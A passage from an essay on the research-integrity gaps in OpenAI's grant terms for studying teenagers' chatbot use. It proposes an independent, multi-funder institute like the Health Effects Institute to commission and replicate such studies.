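The terms don't require preregistration, in which researchers publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they see the data. Suppose a team measures loneliness, sleep, suspicion and schoolwork, and finds that only sleep got worse. If it had named sleep as the main outcome in advance, the result would be fairly strong evidence of harm. Without a registered plan, readers can't tell whether the team made sleep the main outcome afterwards because it was the only clear result, or played down the finding to please the funder.

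OpenAI's public terms also don't guarantee that grantees may publish their results. OpenAI encourages publication but doesn't require it, and grantees must send it a final report on every project. The terms don't give OpenAI the right to block a paper, but grantees may also have to sign an agreement with further conditions. That agreement should state that researchers can publish whatever they find. It should also give the company a fixed period to comment, such as 30 days, without letting it demand changes except to protect users' privacy.

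Finally, OpenAI's own experts and advisers choose the projects. Even if they are fair, they may prefer questions about how to improve the product over questions about whether teenagers should use it. The company could instead pay the money into a fund from which it couldn't withdraw, and an outside panel could then choose the projects.

Air pollution research has used a similar arrangement since 1980. The Health Effects Institute in Boston gets about half its money from the US government and half from the motor industry, and its own scientific committees choose the studies. In the 1990s, industry groups challenged a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality, so it gave the data to the institute, which appointed a new team to repeat the analysis. In 2000 that team confirmed the main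 result.

An institute for chatbot research could take money from several AI companies and from governments, and hold the linked records. It could also commission a second analysis of any important finding, so that neither the companies nor their critics would have to trust a single team. The institute would still need the companies to hand over the records, and so far only the EU has a law that could make OpenAI do so at a researcher's request.
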